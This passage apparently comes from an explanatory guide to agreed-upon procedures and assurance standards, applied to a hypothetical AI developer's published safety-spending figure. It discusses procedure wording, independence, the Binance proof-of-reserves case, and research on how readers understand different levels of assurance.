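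Hiring an AI expert wouldn't turn the opinion into a finding. ISRS 4400 allows experts to carry out procedures, such as a chemist measuring toxins in grain. An AI expert could similarly count how many questions in an evaluation ask for help with a listed weapon, but couldn't measure in this way whether an interpretability project is "really" about safety. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2020), some people who commented on the draft standard worried that experts would bring too much judgement into these engagements. The board answered that the findings must still be factual.

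An accountant working alone would be more limited. *AT Section 201*, the PCAOB's standard for this service, lists interpreting documents outside the practitioner's professional expertise as an inappropriate procedure. Reading research plans to work out what they were for would probably count as that kind of interpretation.

### The American rules

In the United States, the AICPA's rules for this service are in AT-C 215. They used to require the subject of the procedures to follow suitable criteria, which would probably have ruled out this work on Northmere's figure. EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) explains that a revision called SSAE 19 removed this requirement and several others. The revision applies to reports dated on or after 15 July 2021. The PCAOB's standard keeps more of the older approach.

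| | ISRS 4400 | AT-C 215 since SSAE 19 | PCAOB AT 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable criteria for the subject | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Written assertion from the company | Not required | Not required | Generally not required |
| Who must accept the procedures | The party hiring the practitioner | The party hiring the practitioner | Every user named in the report |
| Changing the procedures during the work | Allowed if the parties amend the terms | Allowed, and the parties can also develop them during the work | Allowed if the users accept the changes |
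| Who may use the report | Anyone, unless the practitioner restricts it | Anyone, unless the practitioner restricts it | Only the named users |
| Independence | Only if another rule or the contract requires it | Required, with an exception for some work that law requires | Required |

Allowing general use matters most for a figure that Northmere publishes to everyone. EY gives the example of a large company that wants to show all employees its progress toward its own diversity hiring goals. The company couldn't practically ask every employee to approve the procedures. Northmere would have the same difficulty with its investors, customers and critics.

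The old rule gave readers some control, however. Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) describes a landlord who hires a practitioner to check maintenance costs for a building's shared areas and sends the report to the tenants. Before the revision, tenants who were meant to use the report had to agree that the procedures were sufficient. Now only the landlord has to accept them, though the landlord can still consult the tenants. Northmere could likewise approve, by itself, all the procedures for examining its own figure.

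A practitioner can also start work before the company has reached its own conclusion. EY gives the example of a company that wants a practitioner to help readers judge whether its environmental measures follow a reporting guideline, before the company has judged this itself. Northmere could commission procedures on its project records this year without publishing any total for safety spending.

### Independence

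The international standard, ISRS 4400, requires the practitioner to be objective but doesn't itself require independence. A practitioner who owned Northmere shares would have to keep that interest from influencing the work, but the standard has no general rule that would disqualify them. The international ethics code has no independence rules for this service, so the IAASB concluded that practitioners had nothing to judge their independence against. Instead, the report must disclose whether any independence requirements apply and, if so, whether the practitioner met them.

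If Northmere's own auditor does the work, readers could easily assume that the auditor's usual independence rules cover it. Paragraph A38 suggests agreeing in the contract to follow those rules.

American practitioners normally have to be independent of the party responsible for the subject matter. Since SSAE 19, they can also help write the procedures, so they may be checking their own choices. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's ethics division considers this acceptable because whoever hires the practitioner must also agree that the procedures are appropriate. This reasoning is more convincing when a regulator hires the practitioner than when Northmere does, since Northmere would prefer easy procedures. For a published figure, Northmere should require the practitioner to follow independence rules under either standard, and let outsiders comment on the procedures.

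### Eight procedures for Northmere

Northmere's schedule lists 160 projects, which cost $150 million, and adds $30 million as safety's share of post-training. The practitioner and Northmere might agree on these procedures, shown here with invented findings.

| | Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up the schedule and compare the total with the published figure. | The total was $180 million, the same as the published figure. |
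| 2 | Compare the cost of each of the 160 projects with the ledger and list differences above $50,000. | For 158 projects, there was no difference above $50,000. The schedule was $300,000 higher than the ledger for one project and $200,000 lower for another. |
| 3 | Divide the published figure by research and development expense in the audited accounts, and compare the result with the published percentage. | The result was 18%, the same as the published percentage. |
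| 4 | Obtain the 2,000 preference comparisons that Northmere used to estimate safety's share of post-training, and count them by month. | All 2,000 were from March. |
| 5 | Select 40 of the 160 projects with random-number software, inspect their approval records, and list any without a written purpose. | 3 of the 40 had no written purpose. They cost $2.1 million in total. |
| 6 | For the same 40 projects, compare the date of the approval record with the date of the first cost in the ledger. | 36 records were earlier than the first cost. Four were between 9 and 71 days later. |
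| 7 | Compare the chip-hours on the schedule with the compute log for the 20 most expensive projects. | 19 matched. For one evaluation, the schedule had 1 million chip-hours and the log had 600,000. |
| 8 | List projects that Northmere moved onto or off the schedule by changing their ledger category during the year. | 11 projects costing $9 million moved onto the schedule, nine of them in December. One costing $400,000 moved off it. |

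The first three findings show almost no exceptions, but they don't establish that any of the money went to safety. Readers will have more questions about the later findings. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the gap in the seventh finding is worth $1 million. The December moves could be year-end cleanup or an attempt to reach a target.

The fourth finding could matter most, because a sample drawn from one month may not represent the year. The practitioner can't call the sample biased, since that would be a conclusion, but as another procedure they could ask the head of post-training which subjects the raters worked on in March and report the answer. If the raters worked mostly on weapons questions, readers would have good reason to doubt the $30 million. Under paragraph A45, the practitioner could also ask for the answer in writing.

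The three projects without a written purpose don't count as misstatements, because Northmere has no rule requiring one. They might still be good safety research. From 3 of 40 sampled projects, a reader could estimate that 7.5% of all the projects lack a written purpose, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 20%. The practitioner would report only the count, unless the agreed procedures included that calculation.

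The practitioner also wouldn't judge which differences were large enough to matter. If the parties want to ignore small ones, they have to write a threshold into the procedure, as in the second row. They should choose the threshold carefully. The average project costs less than $1 million, so with a $5 million threshold the report could truthfully list no differences even if the ledger contained no costs for most of the projects.

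The practitioner can recommend that Northmere require a written purpose for every project, but must keep the recommendation clearly separate from the findings.

### Wording the procedures

Paragraph A33 of ISRS 4400 gives examples of words that may be acceptable in a procedure: confirm, compare, agree, trace, inspect, inquire, recalculate and observe. Each describes an action that another person could repeat if the procedure identifies the documents or people involved.

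Paragraph A34 lists words that can be misleading or unclear. "Audit", "review", "opinion" and "conclusion" suggest assurance, as do "we certify" and "we verify" when they describe findings. "Material" and "significant" mean different things to different readers. "Evaluate", "test", "analyze" and "examine" are too vague without details of what the practitioner did.

Suppose Northmere's first draft included these two procedures:

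| First draft | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Review the allocation of post-training costs and determine whether it is reasonable. | Recalculate safety's share by multiplying the $150 million post-training cost in the ledger by the 20% in Northmere's calculation sheet. Compare the result with the $30 million on the schedule. |
| Test significant evaluations and verify that they influenced release decisions. | For each evaluation costing more than $500,000, inspect the release committee's 2026 minutes and report whether they name it. |

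The first version is very close to the IAASB's example of a bad procedure. Readers might take "review" to mean limited assurance, and people can disagree about what is reasonable. Anyone who follows the rewritten version should get the same answer, but the procedure no longer addresses whether 20% was a sensible share. Answering that question requires criteria, however the procedure is worded.

In the second, a dollar amount replaces "significant" and a search of named documents replaces "test". The practitioner might find that 11 of the 14 evaluations appear in the minutes. Readers could then ask Northmere about the other three, though the finding doesn't show that the results of any evaluation influenced anyone.

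Findings also need precise wording. The PCAOB considers it inappropriate to report that one number "approximated" another, so the practitioner should give the difference. It also rejects "nothing came to my attention", which resembles a limited assurance conclusion. The two standards differ on some words, though. One of the PCAOB's sample procedures is to "verify" that a percentage agrees with a schedule.

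### When the company chooses harmless procedures

Northmere could ask for only the first three procedures. The report would accurately list two perfect matches and two small differences, but it would omit the one-month sample, the missing purposes and the December moves.

Paragraph 21 of ISRS 4400 requires the practitioner to understand the purpose of the engagement, and to refuse the engagement if they know of facts indicating that the procedures are inappropriate for that purpose. Paragraph A28 gives the example of procedures chosen to bias users' decisions. Other warning signs are unreliable subject matter and a need that assurance or advice would serve better.

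Suppose Northmere says the purpose is to help investors judge whether its safety figure is well supported, then removes the approval check after learning that some records are missing. The practitioner would have strong evidence that Northmere intended to bias investors. If Northmere had asked for three arithmetic checks from the start, the practitioner might have no such evidence, but could still object that arithmetic is poorly suited to the declared purpose. Northmere could respond by narrowing the purpose to "checking the calculation of the published figure", which the three checks do serve.

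The protection therefore depends heavily on what the practitioner knows and how firmly they respond. The practitioner must state in the report that they make no representation about whether the procedures are appropriate. Under the PCAOB's rules, they also have no duty to work out how the agreed procedures differ from those an examination or review would have required.

Consulting outsiders can make it harder for a company to choose only procedures that are unlikely to reveal problems. Paragraph A29 suggests asking the company to send the planned procedures to intended users, discuss the procedures with them, or get their acknowledgement. Northmere could show its list to several investors and safety researchers before the work starts. If they asked for a procedure covering the December moves and Northmere refused, the practitioner would have to consider why.

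The conditions for accepting an engagement also apply to procedures that the parties add or modify later. The report must include the finding from every procedure the practitioner performed, so Northmere can't have the approval check done and then leave out the three missing purposes. If Northmere cancels a procedure before the practitioner performs it, paragraph A56 allows the report to identify the cancelled procedure and explain the reason, and the contract for a public report should require this.

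The selection of projects can be misleading even when the procedures are good. Under the course-attendance rule, for example, every salary on the schedule could match payroll and the schedule could still be misleading. Northmere should publish the schedule with the report so that readers can see what it counted and subtract what they reject. A practitioner who realises that the schedule is misleading has to decide how to respond, and can't simply continue with the procedures.

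### When readers take the report for an audit

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance is a real example of this problem. After the rival exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, exchanges began publishing "proof of reserves" reports to show that they held the assets they owed customers. The South African branch of the accounting firm Mazars carried out agreed-upon procedures on Binance's bitcoin holdings that December.

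The stated purpose of the resulting *Binance POR Report* (2022) was to offer customers and prospective customers "additional transparency and reassurance" that their assets existed, were under Binance's control and were "collateralized", a term the report defined for itself. Nine days after the report's date, Mazars suspended this kind of work for cryptocurrency companies because it was concerned about how the public understood the reports, according to CoinDesk (2022). Mazars said in a statement, which NPR (2022) also quoted, that the reports were neither assurance nor an audit opinion and gave limited findings about one past moment.

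In February 2023, Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) still mistakenly called the Mazars report an audit. The article also mentioned that critics had found the report incomplete and that an accounting professor had called it "worthless". Northmere's customers could make the same mistake, since even a business magazine did.

The case doesn't establish that Binance meant to mislead anyone. But Mazars accepted a purpose that included reassurance, and a list of findings is a poor way to provide it. The stated purpose of Northmere's report could instead be "to help readers compare Northmere's published figure with its records".

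ISRS 4400 tries to prevent misunderstanding through the wording of the report. Under paragraph 30, the title must identify it as an agreed-upon procedures report, and the text must state that:

- the engagement isn't assurance, so the practitioner gives no opinion or assurance conclusion;
- further procedures might have brought other matters to light;
- the report may not be suitable for another purpose.

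American reports include similar statements. Since SSAE 19, they must also state that the procedures may not cover everything a reader is interested in, and that readers are responsible for deciding whether the procedures suit their needs.

These statements protect readers of the report but do much less for someone who sees only an advertisement claiming that "independent accountants checked our $180 million of safety spending". The practitioner could restrict the report to certain readers, and paragraph A54 lists a high risk of misunderstanding as one reason to do so. The older international standard always required a restriction, but the IAASB removed that requirement because companies often have to give reports to people who weren't parties to the contract. A restricted report would be of little use anyway for a published spending figure.

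Controlling how Northmere describes the work would be more practical. The contract could require Northmere to publish the full report wherever it mentions the engagement, and forbid it from using "audited", "assured" or "verified". If the report includes a summary, ISRS 4400 requires a statement that the summary is no substitute for the full report. Northmere's press release should also mention the exceptions. It could say, "Accountants compared 40 projects with their approval records and found three with no written purpose", which is short and hard to mistake for a clean audit.

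Northmere might also obtain assurance on one part of its spending, such as payments to outside researchers, and commission agreed-upon procedures on the rest. The two reports have to be clearly distinguishable. Otherwise, readers could easily assume that the opinion on the payments also covered the $180 million.

### The precedent of grant spending

Funders already use this service to check whether organisations spent grants on eligible costs. ISRS 4400 gives the eligibility of expenses claimed from a funding programme as an example, and the IAASB reports that demand for the service has grown, particularly because of the need for accountability over grants. Neither source shows how well these checks work, but the standard's guidance suggests why they suit grants.

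Suppose a government agency gives Northmere $5 million for dangerous-capability evaluations. The agreement covers salaries and chip-hours from January to June, but not equipment. The agency asks a practitioner to compare every expense above $10,000 with those rules. The practitioner finds $80,000 of equipment and a $30,000 July salary payment, and the agency refuses to pay the $110,000.

The agency doesn't need an opinion on the whole claim to make that decision. It wrote the rules on eligible costs, so "eligible" has a fixed meaning. It also chose the procedures and understands their limits. Under paragraph A29, a practitioner can compare the planned procedures with written requirements like these, which makes it harder for Northmere to substitute easier ones. Most of these advantages disappear when a company hires a practitioner to check its own undefined figure for the general public.

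A regulator or a group of investors could write one list of procedures for every AI developer and hire the practitioners itself. Totals for safety spending still wouldn't be comparable without a shared definition, but the records would be easier to compare. If 3 of 40 projects at Northmere had no written purpose, compared with 22 of 40 at a competitor, the regulator would know whose records to examine first.

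## Reading a report on safety spending

An assurance report can look much like a list of findings from agreed-upon procedures, since both may be a few signed pages on an accounting firm's letterhead. Suppose Northmere publishes a 60-page document on AI safety that includes its $180 million spending figure for 2026, with a three-page letter from the practitioner at the back. A regulator, investor or journalist can check the letter in the following order, starting with checks that can show it doesn't support Northmere's claim at all.

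### The order of checks

1. Read the title and find the standard. Under ISAE 3000, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, the title must clearly indicate an independent assurance report. If the title is "agreed-upon procedures report", the letter contains only findings. If the practitioner names no standard, the letter may be consulting advice, which the PCAOB's *AT Section 101* requires practitioners to keep clearly distinguishable from attestation. Vague wording such as "performed by reference to ISAE 3000" is also a warning sign, because the practitioner may not have followed the whole standard.

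2. Find the exact figure, period and company. Assurance does not automatically cover everything in a sustainability report, as CFA Institute (2024) points out, and the same is true of a safety report. If the letter covers the $180 million but not the 18% share, the practitioner may not have checked the research budget that Northmere divided by.

3. Open the criteria. Northmere's letter should identify version 1.0 of its basis of preparation, and any link should lead to that version rather than a later one. The practitioner may also explain why they considered the company's own rules suitable. ISAE 3000 suggests this explanation without requiring it, so a regulator could ask for it in advance.

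4. Identify the level of assurance from the wording: "in our opinion" for reasonable, "nothing has come to our attention" for limited. If the letter has separate conclusions on different lines, check each one.

5. Read the summary of the work. A longer summary doesn't mean more work, since the summary is ordinarily more detailed for limited assurance. For Northmere, a reader should look for whether the practitioner drew their own sample of preference comparisons, tested who could edit the compute logs, and searched the rest of the ledger for missing safety projects. Some practitioners also list procedures they did not perform.

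6. Look for limitations. The share of post-training that counts as safety is an estimate, for example. The practitioner may also warn that a funder designed the criteria for its own purposes. The date matters too, because the practitioner has no duty to keep checking the figure after signing the letter.

7. Look for a qualification, usually under a heading such as "Basis for Qualified Conclusion". An "Emphasis of Matter" paragraph is different. It draws attention to something important that Northmere has already disclosed, such as the post-training estimate, and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

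8. Check who commissioned the letter and for whom. Practitioners ordinarily address it to whoever hired them. If the practitioner wrote it solely for one funder, other readers should be careful about relying on it. Even without such a restriction, the practitioner may owe an investor no legal responsibility.

### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

A practitioner modifies the conclusion if the figure is materially misstated or if there is a *scope limitation*, meaning the practitioner couldn't get enough evidence and the effect could be material. The form of the modified conclusion depends on whether the problem is *pervasive*.

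| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| Scope limitation | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if the practitioner judges that it extends beyond specific parts of the figure, or that it affects one part that makes up a substantial proportion of the whole. A missing or wrong disclosure is also pervasive if the practitioner judges it fundamental to users' understanding. Northmere could therefore report the correct $180 million and still receive an adverse conclusion if it left out the breakdown, because readers wouldn't learn that more than half of the money went to security and monitoring.

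If Northmere overstated safety's share of post-training by $12 million and refused to correct it, a qualified conclusion would probably be enough. The error is about 7% of the total and affects one line:

> "In our opinion, except for a $12 million overstatement of post-training costs, Northmere prepared its AI safety spending figure, in all material respects, in accordance with its Basis of Preparation."

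A reader can correct this figure to $168 million. A qualification for missing evidence is less informative. If Northmere had lost the only records supporting $15 million of compute, the correct total might be anywhere from $165 million to $180 million.

An adverse conclusion would be appropriate if Northmere counted all of its post-training and reported $300 million, when its own rules gave $180 million:

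> Northmere did not prepare its AI safety spending figure of $300 million in accordance with its Basis of Preparation, because the figure includes all of its post-training costs.

If Northmere had lost the records for $110 million of the $180 million, the practitioner would probably disclaim a conclusion:

> "Because Northmere could not provide records for $110 million of its AI safety spending, we do not express a conclusion on the figure."

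A disclaimer doesn't mean that the figure is wrong, but it also doesn't support a press release claiming that "accountants found no errors", even if that is literally true. Readers should read the explanation too, because a practitioner who lacks evidence for one part of the figure may also have found a material error in another, in which case the explanation must describe both.

An unqualified conclusion can accompany a wrong figure in one case. Suppose Northmere publishes a statement that its figure follows its rules "except for a $12 million overstatement". If the engagement terms specifically require a conclusion on that statement, the practitioner can give an unqualified one, since the statement describes the error properly. The practitioner must add an Emphasis of Matter paragraph about the error, but someone who reads only the conclusion would miss the error.

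### Correct reports that mislead

**The letter covers only the most flattering line.** Suppose Northmere's spending changes like this in 2027:

| Line | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and evaluations | 50 | 60 |
| Security and misuse monitoring | 100 | 70 |
| Share of post-training | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 160 |

Northmere hires a practitioner to report on the first line alone, then advertises "independently assured growth of 20% in safety research". The growth is real, but total safety spending fell by 11%. Northmere's basis of preparation requires the company to publish all three lines whenever it publishes the total, but still allows it to publish a single line without the total. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to publish the total wherever they publish any part of it.

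Partial assurance isn't suspicious in itself. *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance* (Quick and Yalçin, 2025) cites Mercedes-Benz Group and Schneider Electric as companies that obtained assurance on only some aspects of their sustainability reports. The reader needs to know how the company handled the parts that were not assured.

**The company applies "independently assured" to a whole document.** Northmere could put this label on the cover of its 60-page safety document even if the practitioner tested only one number, on page 41. A reader might assume someone had also tested the claim on page 12 that Northmere's models refuse 99% of dangerous requests.

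ISAE 3000 offers some protection by requiring the practitioner to read the rest of any document that contains both the figure and the letter, and to discuss any material inconsistencies with the company. If Northmere refused to change the cover, the practitioner could withhold the letter, describe the inconsistency in it or withdraw. But the practitioner doesn't have to test the claim on page 12, or read a separate advertisement. Under the standard, a practitioner also shouldn't use a symbol, such as an "assured" badge, unless the written report is readily available with it. Readers have little reason to rely on a badge on Northmere's website that doesn't lead to a report.

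Misleading communication about assurance can hurt honest companies too. In *Too Good To Be True*, Baier, Göttsche and colleagues (2021) studied how a sustainability report's credibility is affected by which topics companies choose to have assured and how they communicate that choice. They warn that misleading communication may discredit ethical assurance practices.

A company can receive a clean opinion on a figure based on a definition that few readers would accept. Suppose a competitor had the same ledger as Northmere but looser published rules, which counted all post-training as safety spending. It could report $300 million and receive a clean opinion, while Northmere would receive an adverse opinion for reporting the same amount for the same work. Both opinions would be correct, because the auditor checks each figure against that company's own rules.

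The competitor's practitioner accepted the rules as suitable, but readers still have to judge the definition for themselves. If the competitor publishes a breakdown, readers can subtract the $150 million of post-training from the total, which leaves $150 million. Without a breakdown, they can't calculate a stricter figure from the clean opinion.

### Whether readers notice the level of assurance

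Recent experiments suggest that attentive readers distinguish reasonable from limited assurance, but not as sharply as auditors do. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for private investors. Participants read a fictional electronics company's disclosure about its water use, with an assurance report at one of the two levels, and rated their confidence in the disclosure from 1 to 11.

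| Participants | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 | 0.9 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The two groups had similar confidence in reasonable assurance, but the students trusted limited assurance more than the auditors did. The evidence that the gap between the groups depends on the level of assurance is modest, because the reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

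The students also had help that Northmere's readers wouldn't get. Anyone who misidentified the level of assurance received feedback and had to answer again before continuing. The results therefore show how people respond once they know the level, rather than how many would notice it in a long document.

In an experiment by Quick and Yalçin, financial analysts in Turkey often missed basic facts about a report's assurance. They read about a fictional construction company's efforts against bribery. The company's report had no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance. Of the 237 analysts who responded, 84 gave the wrong answer when asked whether the report had any assurance, and another 37 misidentified who had provided it.

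Among the 116 remaining analysts, those who saw limited assurance rated its level at about 4.3 out of 7, while those who saw reasonable assurance rated it at about 5.1, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Their average trust in the bribery report was about 3.5 with no assurance, 4.7 with limited and 5.3 with reasonable, so having any assurance seems to have mattered more than having the higher level. When the company's usual auditor provided the assurance, trust was almost the same at both levels (5.2 for limited and 5.1 for reasonable), but those groups had only 23 and 24 people.

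Other findings conflict. According to Quick and Yalçin, a 2009 study by Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart found no link between the level of assurance and the perceived reliability of sustainability reports. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012) found that readers couldn't tell the levels apart unless the reports explicitly compared them. When only the limited assurance report contained the comparison, only better-informed readers could distinguish them.

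That result may explain part of the disagreement, since the limited assurance report in the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues did contain a comparison. ISAE 3000 requires one in limited assurance reports but not in reasonable assurance reports. Practitioners could easily include one in both.

The layout may also matter. *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* (Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues, 2017) compared separate assurance reports with reports that combined financial and non-financial information. Later work on combined reports found that investors judged a company more favourably when its report had limited assurance than when it had reasonable assurance, the reverse of what the standards intend. A developer that put its safety spending figure in the same report as its accounts could create similar confusion.

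Readers may also pay more attention to labels than to the description of the work. *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* (Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney, 2020) compared versions of an assurance report on greenhouse gas emissions. A positively worded conclusion and the label "reasonable assurance" raised readers' confidence, but adding or removing a key procedure made no significant difference. If Northmere's readers behaved the same way, they might not react to a summary showing that nobody had tested the compute logs.

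No known experiment compares readers' confidence in agreed-upon procedures with their confidence in either level of assurance. *Limited Assurance Engagements* provides the nearest evidence, which is older and concerns a different service. It found that bankers thought reviews of interim accounts provided more assurance than they did. Fortune described the Binance procedures report as an audit, which shows that people can mistake one for the other, but not how often they do. A regulator that planned to accept procedures reports on safety spending could test this first by showing people the same $180 million figure with each of the three kinds of letter and asking what the accountant had concluded.
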